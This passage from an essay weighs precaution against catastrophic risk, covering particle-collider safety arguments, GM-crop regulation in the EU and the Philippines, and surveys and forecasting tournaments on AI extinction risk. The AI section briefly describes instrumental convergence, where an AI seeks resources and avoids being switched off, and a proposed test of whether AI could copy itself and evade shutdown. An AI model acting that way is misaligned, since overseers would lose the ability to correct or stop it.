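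After Kent complained, the panel removed these remarks, improved its limits tenfold and said that it relied mainly on theory. Kent understood that the US government had based its approval of RHIC partly on the original version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in 2003.

These are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it, and Kent accepted that the true risk might be zero. He compared them with a British rule for nuclear waste, which he took to forbid a risk above one in a million per year of killing about five people, or 0.000005 expected deaths a year. Applying the same limit on expected deaths to a disaster that kills all six billion people gives a maximum chance of about 10^(−15) per year. Counting the future generations who would never be born lowers it to about 10^(−22).

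People involved in policy at the two laboratories discussed a more lenient standard, which would accept an artificial risk smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent answered that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year couldn't excuse itself by saying everyone dies eventually. But hardly anyone could prove that a new activity meets Kent's own standard, so in practice it would work much like the strong precautionary principle. Still, he was surely right that people with no stake in an experiment should help decide what risk is acceptable before anyone calculates the actual risk.

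### Why our own survival is weak evidence

CERN built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) to collide protons at much higher energies than earlier machines could. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated for CERN that cosmic rays had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes' collisions on Earth without destroying the planet.

Three years earlier, *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) had explained why this is less comforting than it sounds. Even if natural disasters sterilised a typical planet every 10,000 years, anyone alive to check would be on a planet that had happened to escape them. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies the same reasoning to the Earth's record of past catastrophes. It is less clear that this reasoning applies to people who outlive a forecast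 of doom within ten years, since they were already alive when the forecast was made.

One solution is to look at objects whose destruction we would have survived. The other planets in the solar system haven't turned into black holes or strange matter, and astronomers can see stars more than ten billion years old. Vacuum decay is harder to check because the bubble would travel at the speed of light, so nobody could see it before it arrived.

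For this case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation. If such bubbles were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, before a bubble reached them. But the Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, so they concluded that planet-sterilising disasters happen at most about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven report implied that colliders were at least a thousand times less likely than nature to cause one, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the annual risk from colliders below one in a trillion.

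Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that a disaster such as an asteroid impact can destroy only a planet that already exists. Old and young planets would then be equally likely to survive any given period, so we can't infer the risk from the date when ours formed. This is a good objection for asteroids, strangelets and black holes, but not for vacuum decay, which could also destroy a region before it had planets. Kent added that under the Brookhaven panel's most cautious assumptions the factor of a thousand would be only ten, and that a risk of one in a trillion was still far higher than his own standard allowed.

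### The black hole argument

According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), Wilczek had ruled out black holes in 1999 on theoretical grounds that later advances in string theory undermined. In some newer theories, space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances, so the LHC might produce tiny black holes. Stephen Hawking had predicted that black holes evaporate, and ones this small should disappear almost instantly, but no one had observed the evaporation.

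Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong and the black holes did not evaporate. Most of them should start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would also have made charged black holes, which the Earth and the Sun would have stopped and collected with no visible effect. This argument does not cover black holes that are both stable and neutral, but the process that would remove their charge relies on much the same physics as evaporation.

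Giddings and Mangano then assumed that a black hole would be stable and neutral anyway. How fast it would grow depends on the distance below which the extra dimensions strengthen gravity. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer to cause serious harm than the solar system has left. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that are at least a billion years old, because these very dense stars can stop even fast-moving black holes. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance. Where Giddings and Mangano were unsure of something, they assumed the worst.

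This is a much better argument than pointing out that the Earth still exists. Mangano also sat on CERN's five-member safety group, which relied on the paper, and three of the other four members worked at CERN. This is less independence than Kent had asked for, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10^(−40) in a talk at Oxford. A calculation can produce a number that small, but people make mistakes far more often. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent had already warned that even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the possible result is a global catastrophe.

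Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report can at best give P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe *if* its argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen either when the argument is sound or when it isn't, so the total probability is

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

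Suppose a report gives a one in a billion probability of catastrophe, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the report had given a probability of 10%, the same chance of a flaw would hardly have changed the total.

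To show that 1 in 1,000 is not a pessimistic error rate, Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often experts get things wrong:

- Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. One statistical model suggests that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.
- Hospital staff make dosing errors about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on the arithmetic.
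- In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.
- The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.
- Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He didn't know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside.

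They also counted about 30 steps in the CERN physicists' argument about strangelets. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%.

Evidence from hospitals and medical journals is a rough guide to particle physics, and most errors don't reverse a conclusion. A rounding mistake might turn one in a billion into one in 900 million. Counting such slips as flaws raises P(not A), but P(X|not A) should then be much lower. Castle Bravo is more worrying, because competent physicists knew the stakes and still left out the most important reaction.

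A second, independent argument can reduce the risk from a flawed safety argument. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 1 in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake that ruins both, that shared mistake accounts for nearly all of the remaining doubt. Giddings and Mangano's layers of argument help because one can hold if another fails, though some of them rest on related physics and could share a mistake.

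### How dangerous is a flawed argument?

The formula depends heavily on P(X|not A), which can be small because a mistake in a proof of safety doesn't create a danger. Jaffe and colleagues had made this point about the loopholes in their cosmic-ray limits, which wouldn't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely even if they were real. If each of the four conditions for a strangelet disaster has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being true, the chance of disaster without the cosmic-ray argument is 1 in 100 million. If that argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, this adds only 1 in 100 billion to the risk, and a reported risk of 1 in a billion is about right.

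Ord and colleagues thought that a low P(X|not A), the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, needed its own argument. They supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and that the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. For a population of 6.5 billion, P(X|not A) would then have to be below about 0.15%. They thought this too bold to assume without further work, because nobody really knew the value.

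There are reasons to think P(X|not A) is lower. Even if all of Giddings and Mangano's reasoning failed, the LHC would still have to produce black holes before they could do any harm, and it can't if Einstein's theory of gravity holds without extra dimensions. But nobody has a reliable probability for extra dimensions either. In the strangelet example, one mistake in the theory of quarks could make several of the four conditions more likely at once, so multiplying their probabilities may give too small a number. A low P(X|not A) is therefore plausible, but these arguments can't justify anything like 10^(−40).

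Ord and colleagues deny that the formula would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil, because a bare possibility of catastrophe counts both for and against acting. Neil Manson gave much the same reason. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion chance in their example still rises to about one in ten million.

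The formula also applies to arguments for doom. Suppose an argument makes catastrophe 99.9% certain if it is sound, but it has a 20% chance of being flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is 10%. The overall chance of catastrophe is then about 82%. If the argument is as likely to be flawed as sound, the overall chance is about 55%. Either figure would justify drastic precautions if they worked. But a long argument about AI could be wrong at many steps, and a person who accepts that hers could be flawed can't consistently keep putting the chance of catastrophe at 99.9%.

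## Genetically modified crops and the price of precaution

The European Union has applied the precautionary principle to genetically modified (GM) crops since the 1990s, and courts in the Philippines have used the principle to stop farmers from growing them. GM crops are one of the few subjects on which economists have tried to estimate the number of lives lost because of precaution.

### Approval in Europe

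European law requires approval before anyone sells or plants a GM crop, even if there is no evidence that it is harmful. The developer supplies safety data. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) then assesses the risks to health and the environment, partly by comparing the crop with its conventional equivalent. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a decision for national governments to vote on. They rarely reach the large majority they need to accept or reject it, so the Commission usually decides. This is a strong version of the precautionary principle, because the developer has to make the case for safety.

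The rules date from a time when critics called GM products "Frankenfoods". According to Último Segundo's *O que são alimentos editados geneticamente?* (2026), some environmentalists feared allergies and antibiotic resistance, and critics worried that modified genes would spread to other plants and that seed companies would gain power over farmers.

In October 1998 the EU stopped approving new GM crops, although no law required this. In June 1999, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food supply. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, and in May 2004 it approved a GM sweetcorn for import. Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting applies only if people learn something in the meantime, and writing labelling rules did not show whether the crops were dangerous.

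The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all export GM crops, took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. WTO rules let a country restrict imports to protect health if it has assessed the risk, and provisionally if the evidence is too thin for an assessment. In 2006 a WTO panel found "undue delay" in the EU's handling of 24 of the 27 products in dispute. It also ruled against bans in six member countries, because the EU's own scientific committees had had enough evidence to assess those crops. The panel did not decide whether GM crops are safe, whether the EU may require approval before sale, or whether the precautionary principle is part of international law. The ruling left the EU free to be cautious in the decisions it did reach.

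Approval has not led to much planting. In recent years the only GM crop that European farmers could grow was a maize that produces its own insecticide. Since 2015 EU governments have been able to ban an approved crop without showing that it is risky, and 17 of the 28 member states at the time did so. Czech farmers started growing the maize in 2005 but eventually stopped. iDNES.cz's *Jednodušší genetické úpravy rostlin dostaly v EU zelenou* attributes this to the paperwork.

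### The new rules of 2026

In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law on GM organisms also covers newer techniques that edit a plant's own genes. Yet plant breeders who expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutations are exempt from most of those rules. The head of a Czech farmers' union complained to iDNES.cz that the EU was restricting the precise method and allowing the imprecise one.

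On June 17, 2026, the European Parliament voted 431 to 201, with 29 abstentions, to relax the rules for some gene-edited plants (FoodIngredientsFirst, *NGT update*, 2026). The regulation came into force on July 16, but gene-edited plants remain under the old rules until the European Commission starts applying it on July 17, 2028.

The regulation divides these plants into two categories. Category 1 is for plants with a few changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Regulators will check that a plant qualifies and then treat it much like any other, though seed bags must carry a label and organic farmers may not use it. Plants with more than 20 modifications go into category 2 and need a risk assessment, authorisation and full labelling. Plants that tolerate herbicides or make a known insecticide also go into category 2, however small the change, according to the European Parliament's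 *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Plants with genes from species they couldn't breed with stay under the old law.

EFSA considers category 1 plants no riskier than ordinary ones. The German consumer federation VZBV told Ingredients Network that the Commission was "watering down" the risk assessment, and invoked the EU's legal duty of precaution. The new system resembles Alan Randall's sliding scale, on which a weaker threat justifies a weaker remedy. The limit of 20 genetic changes is a crude measure of the threat, though, because one change to a gene that controls a plant's natural toxins could matter more than thirty elsewhere.

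### Repeated exposure to ruin

All of this is far too lenient if GM crops could wreck the world's food supply, as Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Nassim Taleb is a former trader who writes about rare events, and Rupert Read is a philosopher.

They think people should weigh costs and benefits in the usual way when harm stays local. A pedestrian who misjudges the traffic may die, but her mistake doesn't make anyone else walk in front of a car. They put small amounts of nuclear power in the same group, since an accident can be terrible without spreading around the world. The precautionary principle is decisive, in their view, only when harm could spread through a whole system and do irreversible damage. In those cases, they want whoever proposes the activity to show with "scientific near-certainty"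 that it is safe.

The reason for treating ruin differently is that people who take a small risk once usually take it again. Let *p* be the probability that one exposure ends in ruin. The chance of surviving it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of surviving *n* independent exposures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of ruin at some point is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Exposures | *p* = 0.001 | *p* = 0.0001 |
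|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39% |

If *p* is 0.001, a thousand exposures are more likely than not to end in ruin. If the exposures never stop, ruin is practically certain however small *p* is. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable".

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that *p* stays the same and that the exposures are independent. If people learn from experience and halve the risk every time, starting from 0.001, the total risk never exceeds about 0.2%. The assumption of independence matters even more for GM crops. Suppose someone thinks there is a 0.1% chance that genetic modification is inherently ruinous. If a thousand GM crops are planted, her estimate stays at 0.1% rather than rising to the 63% the formula gives, because either all of them carry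 the danger or none does.

Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm from ruin as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny probability of it. This has the same problem as Weitzman's infinite sum. The paralysis objection also applies, because a ban on GM crops would have some tiny chance of ending in ruin too. The argument about repeated exposure doesn't need this assumption, since a 63% chance of losing everything is bad enough even if the loss is finite.

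### Is there a risk of ruin to begin with?

The main objection is that nobody has shown that GM crops carry any risk of ruin. If *p* is zero, the formula gives zero for any number of exposures.

Taleb and colleagues answer that the objection puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Evidence of ruin arrives too late to use, so people would see a record without disasters whether or not the risk was real. They compare someone who trusts that record to a player of Russian roulette who has survived the first shot. Read (undated) goes further in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, saying that people can reasonably avoid new kinds of pollution without any evidence of harm. He calls the usual presumption in favour of new technology "hubristic".

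The record of GM crops can't rule out a small risk of ruin. Farmers have grown them commercially for about thirty years, and the chance of getting through those years unharmed would be 97% if the annual risk of ruin were 0.1%, and about 4% if it were 10%.

But a burden of proof decides who has to produce the evidence once there is a genuine risk, and it can't establish that there is one. Taleb and colleagues accept this in other cases. They don't ask anyone to prove that scratching one's nose won't set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth, because nature has survived trillions of small disturbances. So they need a reason to put GM crops in a different class, and they offer three:

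- Modified plants can breed with wild ones, after which nobody can separate them again.
- Nearly everyone eats them. In 2014 almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans were GM.
- Traditional breeders changed crops slowly and in many places, so a bad variety died out locally. Engineers make a bigger change at once, and farmers may then plant the result across whole continents.

The first two reasons show that any harm could spread, but a harmless gene could spread just as far. The third probably counts against modern farming in general more than against genetic modification. Taleb and colleagues illustrate the danger of planting one variety everywhere with the Irish potato famine, which involved an ordinary potato. Conventional breeders also produced the short-stemmed wheats that spread across Asia and Latin America within a couple of decades in the mid-20th century. Anyone worried about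 uniform crops should want to limit how much land any one variety can occupy, whether or not it is GM. Taleb and colleagues reply that genetic engineering makes uniform planting much more dangerous because the new plants lack a long history of natural selection, but they don't describe how a modified crop would cause the food supply to collapse.

They think biologists have little special authority here, and they joke that nobody asks a mathematician who studies roulette whether he is a carpenter. But the mathematician still has to know how many pockets the wheel has, and biologists are the people who can find out the equivalent facts about GM crops.

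### What researchers have found

In 2016 the US National Academies published *Genetically Engineered Crops*, the most thorough review of the evidence at that time. The committee examined more than 900 publications on crops that farmers had grown for about twenty years. It found no substantiated evidence that GM foods were less safe to eat than conventional ones. Among other things, it compared disease trends in the United States and Canada, where people had eaten GM food since the 1990s, with those in Britain and western Europe, where they mostly hadn't. It found no difference in patterns of cancer, obesity, diabetes, allergies or several other conditions that it could attribute to GM food.

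A comparison of whole countries would miss an illness that is rare or develops very slowly. The committee also said that many of the animal studies were too small or poorly designed to show much, and it had difficulty reaching firm conclusions about long-term environmental change. But it did examine the route to disaster that most worries Taleb and colleagues, the spread of genes from GM crops to wild relatives. This had happened, but the committee found no case in which it had harmed the environment.

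The clearest damage came from the way farmers used the crops. Many American farmers sprayed the same weedkiller year after year on crops engineered to survive it, and weeds evolved resistance. That harm spread and is hard to reverse, but it is expensive rather than ruinous, and people can live with it.

The committee also doubted some of the claimed benefits. Crops that make their own insecticide had reduced losses where pests were bad, but the committee saw no sign that GM traits had made average American yields grow faster. If the committee is right, Europe may have given up fairly little by growing almost no GM crops. Precaution is much harder to justify for a crop designed to prevent disease in poor countries.

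### The Philippine cases

The Philippines has fought over two genetically modified crops, Bt eggplant and Golden Rice. Bt eggplant has a bacterial gene that makes it poisonous to a moth whose larvae can destroy 50–75% of the fruit. The grains of Golden Rice contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A.

In December 2015 the Philippine Supreme Court permanently stopped field trials of Bt eggplant. It also struck down the country's biosafety regulations and halted new applications until the government issued new rules. Philippine court rules require judges to give people's right to a healthy environment the benefit of the doubt when the science is uncertain. The court applied this principle because it considered the science unsettled and the possible harm serious and irreversible.

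Read and Burnham, in *Risky Business*, called the decision the first anywhere in a GM crop case to be based on the precautionary principle. They said that no truly long-term studies of the worst risks existed, and that such studies would have to take place outside the laboratory, though it wasn't clear how anyone could do them safely. If so, no developer could ever meet the burden of proof, because that would require results from experiments the same principle forbids. A small trial on land that researchers can clear afterwards also looks much more like a local risk than a global one. By the ruin argument's own standard, a court could have allowed the trials and still refused nationwide planting.

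The Supreme Court reversed its decision in July 2016. It held that the case was moot because the trials had finished and the permits had expired, and it did not reject this use of precaution.

Philippine regulators working under new rules approved Golden Rice for commercial planting in 2021, the first such approval in the world, and Bt eggplant in October 2022. Supporters expected large gains for farmers. *Insect-resistant Bt eggplant recently approved in the Philippines could triple farmers’ incomes* (2023), published by the Genetic Literacy Project, a website that favours biotechnology, cites a study in which Bt eggplant growers kept about 50,000 pesos of every 100,000 in sales, while growers of conventional eggplant kept about 17,000.

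Greenpeace and other opponents went back to court, and on April 17, 2024 the Court of Appeals in Manila revoked the Golden Rice permit and stopped commercial planting of both crops. According to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*, the judges reasoned that "conflicting scientific views and uncertainties" created potentially grave threats, and told the government to submit proof of safety. The rice institute that helped develop Golden Rice pointed out that regulators in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States had already judged it safe to eat.

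The court's standard made it easy to block a crop. Scientists disagree to some extent about almost everything, so if conflicting views are enough to establish a grave threat, a few dissenters can block any crop. David Resnik's test of plausibility would have required the court to assess the strength of the dissenters' arguments.

The dispute was still going on in June 2026, when Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* referred to Supreme Court rulings that had exposed flaws in the 2021 biosafety rules, without giving their dates or explaining what they meant for either crop. Regulators had nonetheless just approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc for young children and pregnant women. MASIPAG, a network of farmers and scientists, demanded that they suspend the approval, arguing that malnutrition comes from poverty and low wages.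 One of its officers said that replacing traditional seeds with corporate-owned GM crops could trap small farmers in debt.

### The cost of delaying Golden Rice

Vitamin A deficiency blinds up to 500,000 children a year, and half of them die within twelve months of losing their sight, according to World Health Organization figures that TRT World cites. Golden Rice could help only children who eat a lot of rice and too little other food.

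In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman used the fact that India hadn't approved the rice to infer how high its government must have thought the costs of approval were. Approval is hard to undo, so a sensible government would wait unless the benefits exceeded the costs by a good margin. From their estimate of the health benefits, they calculated that the government must have put the costs at $199 million a year or more for waiting to be worthwhile. They also estimated that India lost about 1.4 million life years to the delay over roughly a decade, counting years of blindness and other disability as well as early deaths.

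If officials were weighing costs and benefits as the model assumes, the $199 million is how much harm they must have believed Golden Rice would do, or how much political trouble they expected. It does not measure any harm the rice would actually do. Wesseler and Zilberman took it as a sign of how powerful the opponents were.

The figure of 1.4 million life years is probably too high an estimate of the loss from precaution, because it is based on Golden Rice being available from the early 2000s. The first version, from 2000, had very little beta-carotene, and a much richer one did not appear until 2005. Breeders then had to get the trait into varieties that farmers wanted. Haritha Bollinedi and colleagues bred one form of it into Swarna, a popular Indian rice, and reported in 2017 that the plants were stunted and yielded badly. Earlier approval would not have fixed that, though stricter rules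 for field trials may have slowed the breeding. The benefit also depends on how many people would have eaten yellow rice and how many would have got vitamin A some other way.

Even if regulation caused only three of the ten years of delay, and the rice would have done half as much good as the estimate assumes, the loss would still be about 210,000 life years.

Taleb and colleagues dismiss this kind of argument. They compare growing GM crops to avoid famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and they say that people can treat vitamin A deficiency in other ways, such as adding the vitamin to ordinary food. This last point is a serious one, and delaying Golden Rice does little harm where those alternatives reach everyone. Elsewhere, the comparison with Russian roulette holds only if GM crops might cause a catastrophe.

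As a rough calculation, if ruin shortened eight billion lives by an average of 40 years, the loss would be 320 billion life years. Losing 210,000 life years to the delay is worthwhile if it removes at least a 1 in 1.5 million chance of ruin. This is a point in favour of Taleb and colleagues, because very few safety assessments can exclude a risk that small, and counting future generations would make the acceptable risk much smaller.

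But most faults in a crop would fall far short of ruin. Suppose there is a 1% chance that regulators in several countries have all missed a serious fault in Golden Rice. Delaying it would still do more expected harm than good if fewer than about 1 in 15,000 such faults would lead to ruin. That seems likely for Golden Rice, because beta-carotene is common in food, ordinary rice plants already make it outside the grain, and farmers could stop planting the rice if it made people ill. The case for waiting would be stronger for a plant that spread by itself and produced a substance new to nature.

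Nobody can say which children would have kept their sight if Golden Rice had been available. A child who went blind might not have eaten it, or a vitamin capsule might have saved her sight instead, so her blindness is recorded as a case of malnutrition and no one blames a court or a regulator. If the rice had poisoned her, investigators could have traced the illness to the crop and to the officials who approved it. Officials who want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to delay even when delay is more dangerous. In the passage of the 2024 ruling that TRT World quotes, the judges weigh the threats from planting Golden Rice but do not mention the blindness its developers hoped to prevent.

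## Forecasts of AI catastrophe and how far they can be trusted

Unlike GM crops, which farmers have grown for thirty years, superintelligence has no track record, so people who want to know how likely it is to cause a catastrophe mostly ask experts. Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals.

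### What AI researchers answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, analysed answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest survey, which took place in December 2024, though the results weren't published until September 2026. The main question about extinction in both surveys asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

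| | 2023 survey | 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the analysis | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median answer | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The 2023 median and mean appear in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The 2024 figures appear in a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

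Opinion probably moved less than the doubling of the median suggests. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few of them change their minds. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something like it, depending on the wording. In 2024, the share was 51% across all three versions of the extinction question.

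The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the political writer Richard Hanania reports that a quarter of the researchers in the 2024 survey answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything, which is a fair objection to citing 10% as the expert view. Respondents also gave only a single number each, so the surveys don't show whether someone who answered 10% would have accepted 3% or 30% just as readily.

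### Who answered, and how much they had thought about it

When only 10% or 15% of people respond to a survey, those who answer may differ from those who don't. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never have opened the survey.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that this had much effect. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid participants, and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Her best evidence is that in 2023, respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else, so campaigners against AI can't have produced the result.

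This evidence also implies that many of the answers came from people who had barely considered the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that only 21% of the 111 AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. This idea is one of the main reasons people give for expecting a catastrophe. The experts who knew least about such ideas were also the least worried. This may be because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because only worried people bother to learn about them.

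In 2024, 1,489 people answered some version of the extinction question in the AI Impacts survey, and about 760 of them gave a probability of at least 10%. If every other researcher contacted would have said zero, those 760 would be about 4% of the 19,874 people on the mailing list. That figure is surely far too low, but even 4% would refute the claim that nobody who works on AI takes extinction seriously, which is the first use Grace suggests for the surveys. The surveys are much weaker evidence that the probability is close to 10%.

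Researchers may also hold these numbers loosely. Portfolio cites a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, as Portfolio points out, and the samples were different. Still, someone who firmly believed that AI had a 10% chance of killing or permanently disempowering everyone would probably mention it. The 2024 respondents also split evenly on which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

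### What the question asks

The surveys asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, but news reports often mention only extinction. People could lose control of their future and remain alive, so a researcher who answered 10% might put most of that probability on outcomes in which nobody dies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related distinction between extinction and the collapse of civilisation. A disaster that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived, and anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would kill the survivors.

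AI Impacts randomly gave each person one of three versions of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports 2023 medians of 5% for the version about future AI advances in general, 5% for the version about the same outcome within the next 100 years, and 10% for the version about humans being unable to control advanced AI.

These answers are inconsistent. If humans lose control of advanced AI and this destroys them, then AI advances have destroyed them, so the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. Yet the group gave the narrower outcome twice the probability, perhaps because a specific story is easier to imagine. No single respondent contradicted herself, because each saw only one version of the question. Grace takes the similarity of the answers as a sign that they are robust. That seems right if the claim is only that researchers don't think the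 risk is negligible. But if answers that differ by a factor of two count as similar, then a twofold difference between surveys may not mean much.

The same researchers gave even less consistent answers about when AI will arrive. In the 2024 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they put the same chance on machines being able to take over every occupation only by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of 69 years in the 2023 survey. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see why the dates should be decades apart.

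People who aren't used to small probabilities can give answers that differ even more depending on how the question is asked. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked members of the American public how likely AI was to cause human extinction. The typical answer was around 2% when people had to give a percentage, and around 1 in 30 million when the questionnaire used odds and listed some familiar unlikely events for comparison. AI researchers should be better with numbers, but their "1%" may still mean little more than "unlikely".

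Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that just asking people about extinction encourages them to take it seriously. This could raise some answers above zero, but it doesn't easily explain why a quarter of researchers in 2024 answered 25% or more.

Once a number like 10% is well known, people can repeat it without any new evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the main survey question. The median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers were between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than human experts gave. The models had probably picked up the number from published polls and from choices their developers made in training them. Their answers therefore shouldn't be counted as 241 independent estimates, and estimates from people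 who have read the same polls aren't fully independent either.

### A tournament that changed few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tested whether people who disagreed about such risks could persuade each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. About half were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers. The rest were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars up to a year or two ahead.

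The participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and then in teams that mixed the two. Finally, they read another team's arguments. FRI could not reward participants for being right about extinction by 2100, so it rewarded accurate short-term forecasts, accurate predictions of other participants' long-term forecasts, and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

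Karger and colleagues published the results in 2023. They counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed at least 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Median probability by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

After months of argument, the AI experts' estimate of extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters'. This is strange if the groups respected each other's judgement. Someone who thought both groups were equally likely to be right and averaged their medians would have estimated about 1.7%. Most participants instead behaved as if their own side's judgement was much better. At most one side can have been right about that, so at least one group was probably overplacing itself, in Moore and Healy's terms.

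Superforecasters had a reason to discount the experts' opinions, since many people become experts on the dangers of AI because they already think the dangers are large. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where assuming that nothing dramatic will happen usually works, and experts could reply that this habit is unhelpful when the question is about something unprecedented.

FRI made a second attempt in 2023 with a smaller group and a narrower topic. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Josh Rosenberg and colleagues describe eight weeks of discussion between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

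The participants also looked for questions whose answers by 2030 would bring the two sides closer together. The best one they found was whether independent testers would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, which suggests that a few more years of evidence may not settle the argument.

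Little of the disagreement is explained by the groups not knowing each other's arguments or by doubt that powerful AI is possible. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at most intellectual work by 2100. When FRI asked about very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, the sceptics' median forecast was about 30% and the worried group's was about 40%. The sceptics mostly expected change to come slowly enough for people to respond.

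### Checking the short-term forecasts

By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and nuclear weapons, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

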